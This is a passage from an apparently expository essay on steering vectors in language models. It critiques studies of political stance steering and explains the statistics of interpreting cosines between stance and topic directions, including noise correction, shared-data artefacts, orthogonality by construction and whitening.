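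The same directions had much less effect on a simulated vote. Models instructed to answer as a liberal chose Joe Biden over Donald Trump at every steering strength. For models instructed to answer as a conservative, the effects were weak and inconsistent. A vector that changes the slant of an essay therefore does not necessarily change other behavior associated with an ideology. Zhang suggests that vote choice may depend on other representations, or that the instruction may affect the model too strongly for the vector to counteract it.

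### Steering along a partisan probe

Tam added her partisan probe direction at layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested it on 150 prompts about contested issues. The added vectors were 15% to 30% as long as the activation. If they were roughly at right angles to the activation, normalisation shrank the existing components by only 1% to 4%, which is unlikely to remove a topic.

In one example, the model had to continue a sentence about raising the minimum wage to $15. When steered left, it cites an Economic Policy Institute study as showing that about 41 million low-paid workers would earn more. When steered right, it cites a study by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as showing that the average family would pay about $1,200 more a year. The replies take opposite sides on the minimum wage, but they also discuss different effects of it.

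In other replies, the style changed more than the position. The model called Senator Bernie Sanders "a champion of the working class" when steered in one direction and "the radical left" when steered in the other. It also invented evidence. When steered rightward at 15%, the gentlest setting, on Medicare for All, a proposal for universal public health insurance, it produced a quotation about a tax increase of 20% to 30% and attributed it to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. Tam could find no source for this quotation or for similar statements that the model attributed to real people.

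Sometimes the stance did not reverse. On repealing Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, steering in either direction produced opposition to repeal. The leftward reply quoted a Democratic senator, and the rightward one cited three medical charities. On adding seats to the Supreme Court, the leftward reply had Barack Obama calling the idea a grave threat to democracy, which is closer to the usual Republican view. The rightward reply called it "a power grab by Trump" and then argued that a court of 13 would be constitutional. Tam discusses these replies as changes of register and as fabrications. They also show that the vector reliably changes who the model cites but only sometimes changes its stance.

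Part of the effect of adding a stance vector may be to make the model take a side at all. The published examples show replies steered left, replies steered right, and replies with the partisan component removed, but no unsteered replies. In *The Neutral Mask*, the same Instruct model gave balanced, multi-perspective answers to all 84 prompts it received without steering. If it would have answered the prompts in the published examples the same way, then steering in either direction made it take a side. The contrast between the left-steered and right-steered replies would overstate how far the vector moves the model from one side to the other.

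Tam also tried five prompts that weren't explicitly political, all at 15%. One asked what the American Dream means today. When steered left, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates on how the ideal has served to justify brutality towards people of colour. When steered right, it introduced a conservative radio programme and a book about liberty. Another prompt asked for the best places to move to. The model suggested Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when steered one way, and five cheaper cities, starting with Oklahoma City, when steered the other way.

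She describes the replies about buying a car and about home energy as unaffected. The two energy replies are almost identical, but the car replies differ. The leftward one recommends a Honda CR-V, and the rightward one lists electric and hybrid cars, starting with a Tesla. This difference runs against the political stereotype, so it may well be chance. The difference between Portland and Oklahoma City may also be partly chance, and measuring how much would require repeated replies at each setting.

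The American Dream replies are harder to explain by chance, and they count against the behavioural claim because much of the second reply is about a different subject from the first. But Tam presents her results through examples, without scoring stance or topic, and doesn't report how many of the 150 prompts showed each pattern.

### The same shift in two models

In her second paper, Tam steered with smaller pieces of the partisan direction, using five features from her sparse autoencoder, and compared the Instruct model with its base model. She used the full probe direction as a control. She tested each of the six directions at five strengths from −6 to 6 on 12 prompts, which gave 360 replies per model.

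Adding a feature vector $d$ with strength $\alpha$ shifts a text's partisan score by exactly $\alpha\,(d\cdot\omega)$, where $\omega$ is the probe. At a strength of 6, feature 9036, which responds to attacks on the Biden administration, shifted the score by 1.46, and feature 19268, which responds to progressive advocacy, shifted it by −1.28. These shifts are the same in both models because they depend only on the two vectors. They are large compared with the Instruct model's scores on the 84 unsteered prompts, which ranged from −0.011 to 0.388.

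Adding the full probe direction at a strength of 6 shifted the score by 12. The shift would have been 6 if both vectors in the calculation had length 1 and pointed the same way, so at least one must have been longer. This doesn't affect the comparison between the models, but it makes the sizes of the shifts harder to interpret.

The generated texts did not track the probe scores. When the base model continued a sentence about diversity programmes in the federal government, adding feature 9036 produced text that called them "a joke", and adding feature 19268 produced text that called them a moral imperative. The Instruct model's text described what the programmes are for in both cases, with slightly different framing. When the prompt was about cooking steak, the feature vectors made no appreciable difference to either model's advice. The same shift in probe score can therefore accompany a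 reversal of stance in one model's text and almost no change in another's.

Tam concludes that alignment training, which turned the base model into the Instruct model, cut the causal path from partisan directions to the text. Taken literally, this seems to conflict with her first paper, in which adding the probe direction to the same Instruct model did change its stances. She cites that result as evidence that the path can be reactivated. It is hard to tell whether the added vectors were equally strong, because the first paper gives strength as a share of the activation's length and the second gives it in absolute units. The prompt formats may also have differed, since some replies in the first paper resemble web articles with bylines, while the Instruct model's replies in the second resemble chat answers. The safer conclusion is that adding single features at the strengths used in the second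 paper did not overcome the Instruct model's tendency to give balanced answers.

The evidence on topic again consists of unscored examples. The base model's steak recipe is useful because the same vector that changed the model's stance on diversity programmes didn't change the recipe. The Instruct model's recipe is much less informative. The vector hardly changes that model's stance on anything, so the recipe can't show that stance can change while topic stays the same.

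### Bornfree's claim and the topic gate

Micah Bornfree claims that the stance direction is orthogonal to topic, but none of these papers makes that claim. Bornfree co-created the Occupy Wall Street protests and built Outcry, an AI mentor for activists that runs on a model with 8 billion parameters.

To make the vector, Bornfree asked the model the same political questions under two personas, an insurrectionary anarchist and an electoral reformist. The vector is the difference between the two sets of activations, averaged over 40 question pairs. Outcry adds it at layer 17 of 36, and a slider sets the strength. At 0% the model recommends mutual aid and community gardens, and at 80% it writes about collapsing illusions and calls to arms.

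The evidence for orthogonality is that this vector has "almost zero correlation" with the vector that makes the model talk about politics at all. The essay is one practitioner's account of one model, and it gives no cosine value, instead referring readers to a research report on Outcry's website. "Topic" here means politics as opposed to everything else, which is much broader than abortion or taxes. Because both personas answered the same political questions, the subtraction would have cancelled most of what their answers had in common, including that they were about politics. This design should therefore produce a roughly similar low correlation even in a model whose later layers mix ideology and topic.

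According to Bornfree, adding a little of the stance vector makes the model's answers slightly more political, and adding a lot makes it frame everything in terms of power and resistance. A larger addition therefore increases the amount of politics in the replies as well as changing its kind. This fits badly with the essay's claim that one can change what the model thinks about power "without changing whether it discusses power".

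Outcry also has a gate that switches steering off for non-political text. Before adding the vector at a token, the program computes the cosine between the current activation and a vector for political topics, and it skips the addition if the cosine is below 0.08. The stated purpose is to keep revolutionary rhetoric out of an answer about sourdough bread. The gate would be unnecessary if the stance vector left the amount of politics in a reply unchanged.

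Bornfree could answer that the two vectors are still at a right angle. They may be, but the 19 layers above could still turn a push towards anarchism into words about the state, because anarchism seldom comes up in text about anything else. This answer keeps the geometric claim but gives up the behavioural one, which a user of the slider would care about.

The essay also doesn't specify whether the near-zero correlation is for the full vector or for the version used for steering. For steering, Outcry keeps only the 512 entries that best separate the two personas and sets the other 3,584 to zero. Setting entries to zero can change the vector's angle with other vectors. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are orthogonal, but setting the second entry of $(1,-1)$ to zero gives $(1,0)$, whose cosine with $(1,1)$ is 0.71.

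Bornfree reports that this masking allows stronger steering before the replies become incoherent, and attributes this partly to a smaller increase in the activation's length. Aparin and Gaintseva's results make that explanation doubtful, because in their strongest setting a moderately longer activation made the model more fluent. Removing noisy entries, the other benefit the essay mentions, may matter more.

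When the gate is on, a recipe without politics shows only that the gate worked. A fair test would be to switch the gate off, request the same recipe many times at 0% and at 80%, and compare how much of each answer is about politics.

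## What a cosine near zero can and cannot show

Suppose a researcher extracts a stance vector and a topic vector for the minimum wage from a model whose activations have 4,096 entries, and finds a cosine of 0.02 between them. This does not establish that the model keeps stance and topic apart, because most pairs of random vectors of that size are about as close to a right angle. Noise in the estimates can also make two related directions look nearly perpendicular, and one convenient way of making the topic vector pushes the cosine towards zero whatever the model does. Even if the true cosine is small, the overlap can matter when the steering vector is long.

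### The check, step by step

Computing a cosine takes one line of code. Most of the work goes into the comparisons that make it interpretable:

1. Choose a model, a layer and a rule for picking tokens, and use the same ones for both vectors.
2. Make the stance vector $s$ from texts on both sides of the topic, matched for subject and format. Make the topic vector $t$ from other texts on the topic that take no side, minus unrelated texts in the same format.
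3. Split each set of texts into two halves and make a vector from each half.
4. Compute the cosine between $s$ and $t$, and compare it with the cosines between $s$ and many other vectors made in the same way.
5. Use the agreement between halves to correct the cosine for noise.
6. Work out how far the intended steering vector would move an activation along $t$, and compare this with the distance along $t$ between texts on the topic and unrelated texts.

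The subtraction in step 2 matters because activations share a large common part. *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) studied three models that produce both text and images. In the middle layers of one, UniAR, the activations of two random text tokens had an average cosine of 0.75. A topic vector made by averaging activations without subtracting anything would mostly reflect this common part.

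### What chance would give

Random directions in a space with $d$ dimensions are nearly orthogonal when $d$ is large. The squared entries of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, and all entries have the same distribution, so each squared entry averages $1/d$. If we rotate the axes so that a fixed direction lies along the first axis, the cosine between that direction and the random vector is the vector's first entry, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) derives the full distribution and notes that over 99.7% of random pairs have a cosine within three standard deviations of zero.

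The cosine between two random vectors with 4,096 entries has a standard deviation of 0.016, so a cosine of 0.02 is quite ordinary. Outcry's steering vector keeps only 512 entries. If the other vector keeps the same 512, the standard deviation rises to 0.044. If the other vector keeps all 4,096, the standard deviation stays at 0.016, because that vector is still random in every dimension.

A cosine of 0.02 is therefore no sign that the model treats ideology in any special way. A cosine can also be unlikely to arise by chance and still be small. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that in models with 2,560 to 4,096 entries per activation, a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations from zero. Zeng and colleagues call a cosine above chance if it exceeds two standard deviations, $2/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 in their models. They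 compared vectors for the same concept extracted from text and from images. For happy against sad, the two vectors had a cosine of 0.47 in UniAR's middle layers, which is 30 standard deviations from zero. In another model, Emu3.5, the cosine was 0.09, which is six standard deviations from zero but still small, and Zeng and colleagues describe this model's cosines as close to zero for every concept except colour.

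Random vectors are also a poor substitute for the vectors that researchers extract from text. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used difference of means to extract vectors for 1,036 concepts, such as honesty or warmth, from open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They paired each concept with an opposite and had two language models write 1,000 stories for each pole. Each pair of stories had the same setting and characters.

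These vectors crowd together. In Qwen3-8B, the 1,036 vectors had an effective dimension of 10.3, a measure that would equal 10 if they were spread evenly over ten orthogonal directions. The typical size (root mean square) of a cosine between two of them is therefore $1/\sqrt{10.3}$, or 0.31. This figure is calculated from the published dimension, but individual results fit it. The vector for warmth against coldness had a median cosine of 0.163 with the other 1,035 vectors, and a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy against indifference.

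If the concept cosines, whose typical size is 0.31, had a bell-shaped distribution, only about one pair in eight would lie within 0.05 of zero, compared with nearly every random pair. A cosine of 0.02 is therefore less expected than the comparison with random pairs suggests, while a cosine of 0.1 is unremarkable, even though it is six standard deviations from the average for random pairs. However, the concepts came from a list for AI safety, and many of them line up with a general contrast between good and bad, which accounts for nearly a quarter of the vectors' total squared length. Cosines between political stances and topics might typically be closer to zero.

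A better comparison for the minimum wage would be the cosines between its stance vector and the topic vectors for several dozen other subjects, such as bread, football and cars. If those cosines are also typically around 0.02, the angle between the minimum wage's stance and topic vectors is not unusual. If they are typically around 0.2, the researcher has found something about the minimum wage that needs explaining.

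*SteerCheck* (2026), a method for auditing claims about steering vectors, adds two comparisons that are stricter than a comparison with random vectors. One uses random directions within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most. The cosine between two random directions in eight dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt 8$, or 0.35, so large values are common.

The other control keeps the original texts. For each contrast pair, the researcher takes the difference between the two activations, flips its sign at random, and averages the results. This scrambles which side is which but keeps the vocabulary and format. If the scrambled vectors are as close to orthogonal to the topic direction as the real stance vector is, the near-zero cosine has little to do with stance.

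SteerCheck warns that scrambled vectors can still resemble the original, and collecting more pairs doesn't prevent this. With $n$ pairs, the random signs leave roughly $1/\sqrt n$ of the stance difference in the average. The noise shrinks at the same rate, so the ratio of stance difference to noise stays the same.

### How noise hides an overlap

A vector made from a limited number of texts is the true difference plus noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise is roughly at a right angle to everything else. The noise therefore hardly changes the dot product between the stance and topic vectors, but it makes both vectors longer. The cosine is the dot product divided by those lengths, so the noise moves it closer to zero.

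Let the estimated stance vector be $s+e$, where $e$ is the noise. Its reliability is the share of its squared length that is not noise:

$$r_s=\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2+\|e\|^2}.$$

This is also the cosine to expect between two estimates of $s$ made from separate sets of texts of the same size. With $r_t$ for the reliability of the topic vector,

$$\cos_{\text{observed}}\approx\cos_{\text{true}}\times\sqrt{r_s\,r_t}.$$

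If the true cosine is 0.5 and the reliabilities are 0.3 and 0.4, the observed cosine is about $0.5\times\sqrt{0.12}$, or 0.17, which makes a substantial overlap look weak.

The researcher can estimate each reliability from split-half agreement, the cosine between vectors made from two separate halves of the texts. Each half has half as many texts, so the squared length of its noise is twice as large, and the agreement understates the reliability of the full vector. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

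$$r=\frac{2\,r_{1/2}}{1+r_{1/2}}.$$

In the example, the halves of the stance vector would agree at about 0.18 and those of the topic vector at 0.25. The formula turns these into 0.3 and 0.4, and dividing 0.17 by $\sqrt{0.12}$ recovers the 0.5. A single split can give too high or too low an estimate by chance. In brain research, where this correction is common, *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes averaging over many splits as the usual practice.

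Results from Scherbakov and colleagues let us check whether noise in language model activations follows this rule. They found that vectors from two separate sets of 8 stories per pole had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. For $m$ times as much data, the formula becomes $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$. With $m=16$, it predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories per pole, the same range they report.

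The same formula gives 0.76 to 0.82 for 40 texts per side, the number of question pairs behind Bornfree's stance vector. If Outcry's answers were about as noisy as these stories, and its politics vector was at least as reliable, noise would reduce a true cosine by only about a quarter. So noise probably doesn't explain Bornfree's near-zero correlation, although the essay doesn't report the split-half agreement needed to confirm this.

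A vector that classifies new texts well can still be a bad basis for measuring an angle. When Scherbakov and colleagues used only 8 stories per pole, the median vector in each model separated unseen stories well, with AUCs from 0.81 to 0.93 across models. A vector classifies well if it ranks most texts correctly, and noise at a right angle to the real difference often does little harm to the ranking but much more to the cosine.

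In Zeng and colleagues' data, the correction can rule out noise as the explanation for a cosine near zero. Most of their vectors had a split-half cosine of at least 0.91, but those of some image vectors, including the emotion vector in Emu3.5, ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. Even if the emotion image vector was at the bottom of that range, its reliability would be 0.62. The reliability of the emotion text vector would be at least 0.95, so the observed cosine of 0.09 between the two would correspond to a true cosine of at most about 0.12. The text and image vectors for emotion therefore point in very different directions in that model.

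*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same reasoning to defend a finding of almost no correlation. The paper measured how irrelevant text in a prompt changes the answers of eight language models, and found that the questions affected in one model were largely unrelated to those affected in another. On one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, every model's reliability was at least 0.75, so noise would have lowered a true correlation of 0.5 to no less than 0.37.

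The correction enlarges errors along with the cosine. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, it turns a chance error of 0.016 into one of about 0.045. If both reliabilities were 0.05, the error would be about 0.31, too large to tell orthogonal directions from heavily overlapping ones. These error figures are probably too low, because real noise tends to concentrate in the directions along which activations vary most. Repeating the whole calculation on random resamples of the texts gives a more realistic range.

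### When shared material inflates a cosine

Independent noise in two vectors lowers their cosine, but noise they share can raise it. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are unrelated random vectors of equal length, and we compare $x-z$ with $y-z$. The dot product is about $\|z\|^2$ and each difference has a squared length of about $2\|z\|^2$, so the cosine is about 0.5. Topic vectors computed against the same small set of recipes have this problem.

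The remedy is to compare vectors that have no texts in common. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) gives a correction of this kind for comparing two sets of noisy measurements. Adapted to vectors, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two halves of the stance data and $t_1$ and $t_2$ for those of the topic data, it is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\big[\cos(s_1,t_2)+\cos(s_2,t_1)\big]}{\sqrt{\cos(s_1,s_2)\,\cos(t_1,t_2)}}.$$

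The original combines the two cross-comparisons with a geometric mean, which fails if one of them is negative. An ordinary average avoids that problem, which matters when the true value may be zero. No Spearman–Brown step is needed because every cosine in the formula comes from half the data. Scherbakov and colleagues took a similar precaution by using one half of the stories for each concept and the other half for its nearest neighbour when they compared the two.

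A random split isn't enough if both halves share something irrelevant, such as the same authors. In *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli (2026) used recordings from ten speakers to study directions for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli made each direction by subtracting the mean activation on neutral recordings from the mean on recordings of one emotion, such as anger, and then compared directions from one half of the speakers with those from the other half.

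Across different speakers, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise. Anger and surprise are therefore almost as similar as two measurements of anger, although 0.60 would be only a moderate overlap if repeated measurements of an emotion matched perfectly. Kuli's reported margins imply that surprise had a cosine of roughly 0.61 to 0.65 with itself. Dividing 0.60 by the geometric mean of the two self-cosines puts the true cosine between anger and surprise above 0.9.

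The cosines between emotions were higher when Kuli made the directions from all ten speakers. They fell by about a third when Kuli compared directions made from separate speakers, and Kuli attributes the fall to speaker identity. Speaker identity probably explains only part of it, because directions from five speakers are also noisier than directions from ten, which lowers the cosines between them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a self-agreement of 0.65 between halves implies 0.79 for the full set, so noise alone would lower the cosines by nearly a fifth. Shared speakers may account for about half of the fall.

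*Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar comparison. It splits its data by patient and uses split-half agreement, rather than 1, as the benchmark for the cosine between two directions. The equivalent for Tam's tweets would be to split them by member of Congress, so that no politician's personal style contributes to both halves.

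The same caution applies to synthetic data. Scherbakov and colleagues found a median cosine of 0.994 to 0.995 between vectors from random halves of their stories, but about 0.87 between vectors from stories written by two different models. All of Hu and colleagues' political statements came from GPT-4o, so a random split of them would probably overstate how closely the directions would match those from other writers' text. Topic vectors seem to stay similar across some quite large changes in the text. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), topic vectors extracted from different languages had cosines of about 0.8, in four models much larger than those in the political studies.

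Format can also create an overlap between stance and topic, since a stance vector can pick up formal wording, as Tam's probe did. If the texts about the minimum wage are more formal than the recipes they are compared with, the topic vector will contain formality too, and this shared formality will raise the cosine. If the true cosine is negative, the increase could bring it close to zero.

### A right angle by construction

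The earlier method makes both vectors from the same partisan texts, with the topic vector ending at the midpoint between the sides. This alone can produce a cosine near zero. That conclusion comes from a short derivation using the definitions of the vectors, not from a published result.

Let $a$ be the vector from the mean of the unrelated texts to the mean of side A's texts, and $b$ the corresponding vector for side B. The stance vector is $a-b$. The topic vector is $\tfrac12(a+b)$, which has the same direction as $a+b$. In their dot product, the two $a\cdot b$ terms cancel, leaving $\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2$. Therefore

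$$\cos(a-b,\;a+b)=\frac{\|a\|^2-\|b\|^2}{\|a-b\|\,\|a+b\|}.$$

The numerator depends only on how far each side is from the unrelated text. If the distances are equal, the cosine is exactly 0 whatever the angle between $a$ and $b$, for the same reason that the diagonals of a rhombus cross at right angles.

Suppose $\|a\|=10$, $\|b\|=9$ and $a\cdot b=45$, so that $a$ and $b$ are 60 degrees apart. The cosine between $a-b$ and $a+b$ has numerator $100-81=19$. Its denominator is the product of the lengths $\sqrt{181-90}=9.54$ and $\sqrt{181+90}=16.46$, so the cosine is 0.12. If $\|b\|$ were also 10, the cosine would be 0.

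Texts for and against a higher minimum wage are likely to be about equally far from unrelated text such as recipes, especially if the researcher has matched them for length, format and subject. A cosine near zero may then reflect good matching more than anything about the model. It is more informative when the two sides are close together, because even a modest difference in their distances from the recipes then produces a large cosine. For example, if the two sides are 10 and 9 from the recipes and 2 from each other, the cosine is 0.50. When the sides are this close, a value near zero would show that they are almost equally far from the recipes, but not that the model represents the topic separately from the stance.

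Suppose a model has no general representation of the minimum wage, only one vector for text in favour of raising it and another, unrelated vector for text against. If the two vectors are equally long, their difference is orthogonal to their midpoint. A researcher who took the difference as the stance direction and the midpoint as the topic direction would therefore find a cosine of zero, even though the model has no separate representation of the topic.

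Scherbakov and colleagues report a real example of this construction. For each pair of opposite concepts, they computed the difference between the two poles and a "shared situation" direction, which runs from the mean of all stories to the midpoint between the poles. In Qwen3-8B, the mean cosine between these two directions was 0.00 ± 0.02 at every layer. The geometry makes a value near zero likely whenever the stories for the two poles are about equally far from the average story, and the pipeline matches those stories closely. The result is therefore less striking than it looks beside the cosines between different concept vectors in the same model, which are typically around 0.3, as calculated above. The figure is also a mean of positive and negative values, so individual pairs may be further from zero.

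In the same experiment, the model's MLPs changed the two directions in similar ways even though they were at right angles. An MLP is a network within each layer that processes one token's activation at a time. In the middle layers, the MLPs' output partly cancelled both directions at almost the same rate. At block 10, it removed about 0.096 of the length of one and 0.098 of the other. Later MLPs built both up again. These similar rates don't prove that the model mixes the two, since a layer that shrank every direction equally would give the same numbers. The attention heads at block 19 did treat them differently, adding more to the contrast between the poles than to the shared situation.

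A topic vector from independent data avoids the problem if it doesn't use the midpoint between the sides. The researcher could take the vector for encyclopedia-style texts about the minimum wage that take no position, and subtract the vector for similar texts about other subjects. The result, scaled to length 1, is the topic direction $u$. Its dot product with the stance vector is $a\cdot u-b\cdot u$, the difference in how strongly the two sides' texts register as about the minimum wage. The construction doesn't force this difference to be zero.

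Suppose $\|a\|=\|b\|=10$ and $a\cdot b=50$. The cosine between the stance vector $a-b$ and the midpoint direction must be 0 because $a$ and $b$ have equal length. But if side A's texts score 8 on average along the independent direction and side B's score 5, the stance vector's dot product with that direction is $8-5=3$. The stance vector has length 10, so the cosine is 0.3.

New texts alone are not enough, because a fresh sample of partisan texts, half from each side, estimates the same midpoint and will tend to give the same zero. Texts that present both sides' arguments equally will also tend to give it, to the extent that their activations average those of the two sides. It therefore matters for Bornfree's claim whether the politics vector came from the two personas' answers or from another kind of political text.

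### From an angle to a distance along the topic

Suppose the ideology and topic vectors have a cosine of 0.1, even after the researcher has dealt with noise and shared material and taken the topic vector from independent texts. Adding the ideology vector then still moves the activation along the topic direction. This shift grows with the length of the added vector, as does the effect on what a later layer reads from the activation. A vector of length 30 produces a shift of $30\times0.1$, or 3 units.

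The natural yardstick is the topic gap, the distance along the topic direction between the average activation on the topic and the average on unrelated text. If the gap is 6 units, the stance vector has moved the activation half of the way from recipes to the minimum wage, or half of the way back if the cosine is negative. The same calculation for other values gives:

| Cosine with the topic direction | Movement from a vector of length 10, as a share of a topic gap of 6 | Movement from a vector of length 30 |
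|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (one standard deviation of chance) | 3% | 8% |
| 0.05 | 8% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 150% |

With a vector of length 30, the movement stays below a tenth of the gap only if the cosine is below 0.02 in absolute value. About one in five random directions would not meet this condition.

Reversing the steering also reverses the movement along the topic direction, so if steering left moves the activation 3 units towards the topic, steering right by the same amount moves it 3 units away. The left-steered and right-steered activations then differ by 6 units along that direction, which equals the whole topic gap, even though the cosine is only 0.1. Comparing left-steered replies only with unsteered ones would miss half of this difference.

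Long vectors often take activations well outside the range of ordinary text. In the earlier example with distances of 10 and 9, the two sides were 9.54 apart, so a steering vector of length 30 is more than three times as long as the distance between them. A vector just long enough to move an activation from one side's average to the other's would shift it only about 1 unit along the topic, or a sixth of the gap.

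This calculation should use a cosine corrected for noise in the topic vector but not in the stance vector, because the goal is to find out what the stance vector does when it steers the model, and its noise is part of that effect. The lengths and the gap must be measured in the same coordinates as the cosine, since whitening, which rescales activations so that they vary equally in all directions, changes all three.

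A carefully measured cosine can therefore support an upper limit on how far the stance vector moves the activation along the topic direction. Suppose the corrected cosine for the minimum wage is 0.02, and resampling the texts gives a range from −0.01 to 0.05. A stance vector of length 10 would then move the activation along the topic direction by at most 8% of the gap, and one of length 30 by at most 25%. These limits apply only to the direction and layer measured. In image models, for instance, *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) found that the method whose concept vectors were closest to orthogonal could still harm performance on images that didn't contain the concept it removed.

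## How the choice of coordinates and of several directions changes the angle

The ordinary dot product gives every entry of a vector the same weight. Other weightings are equally valid mathematically, and switching between them can make a right angle acute or obtuse without changing the model. A cosine also compares only two directions, but a model may use several to represent a topic or an ideology.

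### Correlated coordinates

Take a model whose activations have only two entries, and let the topic direction be $t=(1,0)$ and the stance direction $s=(0,1)$. Their cosine is 0. Now suppose that across many texts each entry has a variance of 1 and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so a text that is high on one is usually high on the other. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.8\\-0.8&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

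Whitening is a change of coordinates that removes such correlations. It multiplies each activation by a matrix $W$, chosen so that the new entries are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) gives the requirement as $W^\top W=\Sigma^{-1}$. Many matrices satisfy it, because whitened coordinates stay white under any rotation, but they all produce the same angles, since

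$$(Wa)\cdot(Wb)=a^\top\Sigma^{-1}b.$$

In the example, $t^\top\Sigma^{-1}s=-0.8/0.36$, while $t^\top\Sigma^{-1}t$ and $s^\top\Sigma^{-1}s$ both equal $1/0.36$. The cosine after whitening is therefore −0.8, so whitening changes the angle between the two directions from 90 degrees to about 143.

The sign is negative because the texts spread widely along $(1,1)$ and very little along $(1,-1)$, so whitening shrinks the first direction and stretches the second. The topic and stance directions have opposite components along $(1,-1)$, and stretching makes those components the largest part of each.

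This matters for steering because the linear probe that best separates texts on the topic from unrelated texts also uses the inverse covariance. As with the logistic regression in the formality example, its weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}t$, here $(1,-0.8)$. It subtracts 0.8 times the second entry because that entry predicts much of the irrelevant variation in the first. Adding the topic vector raises the probe's output by 1, and adding the stance vector lowers it by 0.8, even though the two vectors are orthogonal.

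A stance vector that doesn't change this reader's output must point along $(0.8,1)$, since $0.8-0.8=0$. Before whitening, its cosine with the topic direction is 0.62. In general, steering along the stance direction leaves the best linear topic reader's output unchanged if and only if the stance and topic directions are orthogonal after whitening.

$\Sigma$ is the covariance among texts within one group, such as the texts on the topic. Computing it over both groups combined would change the size of a whitened cosine but not whether the cosine is zero.

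A whitened cosine is another guess about what a model's later layers do, because those layers may not extract the topic in the best linear way. It is also hard to estimate. For activations with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, and it has no inverse unless the texts used to estimate it outnumber the entries. A typical steering vector is built from only a few hundred texts. Researchers can make $\Sigma$ invertible by adding a constant to its diagonal, but a larger constant brings the result closer to the ordinary cosine.

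Whitening also can't identify the topic and stance directions, so the researcher still has to supply them. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that being uncorrelated is a weaker condition than being independent, and that any rotation of whitened data is still white.

### Which angles belong to the model

Park, Choe and Veitch show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that training does not single out one inner product (a generalization of the dot product). The model's last step takes the dot product of the final activation with a stored vector for each token. If we multiply every final activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and every token vector by the inverse of its transpose, $A^{-\top}$, these dot products stay the same. The model therefore assigns each token the same probability as before, but the angles between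 its activations can change.

For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This change of coordinates leaves the topic direction at $(1,0)$ and turns the stance direction from $(0,1)$ into $(1,1)$, so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71. A reader's weights change from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-1)$, and their dot product with the new stance vector is $1-1=0$, the same as before.

Yao and colleagues generalise this. Under an invertible linear change of coordinates $A$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$ and a reader $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, so $w\cdot v$ stays the same. The read-out claim concerns this product, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates. The geometric claim concerns the angle between two steering vectors or two readers, which does depend on them.

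Some parts of a model allow more changes of coordinates than others. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products, so any invertible change to the query or key matrix can be offset by changing the other. Yao and colleagues conclude that what the model computes does not determine the angles between keys. The position encoding in Llama models allows only some of these changes.

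The same reasoning applies to the head outputs that Kim and colleagues probed, because a matrix multiplies them too. Two models that write exactly the same text could therefore have different angles between two such probes.

Fewer coordinate changes preserve the model's output in the residual stream than inside an attention head. Normalisation depends on the activation's ordinary length, so stretching the stream would generally change the output. Rotating the stream, with matching changes to the weights, would preserve the output, but it would also preserve angles. The ordinary cosine is therefore better justified in the residual stream than inside a head.

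Yao and colleagues accept the objection that an angle in one trained set of weights is a fact about the model people actually use. They add that a researcher who wants to make a more general claim must show that the angle is stable across training runs.

### The causal inner product

If training doesn't determine an inner product, a researcher needs another reason to prefer one. Park, Choe and Veitch base theirs on which concepts can vary independently. They define a concept by pairs of outputs that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen" for male–female. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Male–female and English–French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian are not separable, because a word can't switch to French and to Russian independently.

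A causal inner product is defined as any inner product under which all separable concepts are orthogonal. The empirical question is whether a formula that does not use the concepts produces such an inner product.

To get a formula, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are unrelated. Learning that the token is French, for instance, reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. This narrows the options but leaves one free number per dimension. They say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and take the simplest case:

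$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,b,$$

where $\gamma$ is the stored vector of a random token. This is whitening applied to the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which uses the formula to compare languages inside models, writes it as the ordinary dot product after multiplying each token vector by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$.

A right angle under this product has a direct consequence for steering. Let $\gamma_W$ be the male–female direction among token vectors and $\gamma_Z$ the direction from lower-case to capitalised words. Steer by adding $\alpha\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\gamma_W$ to the final activation. The log-odds of "King" over "king" then change in proportion to

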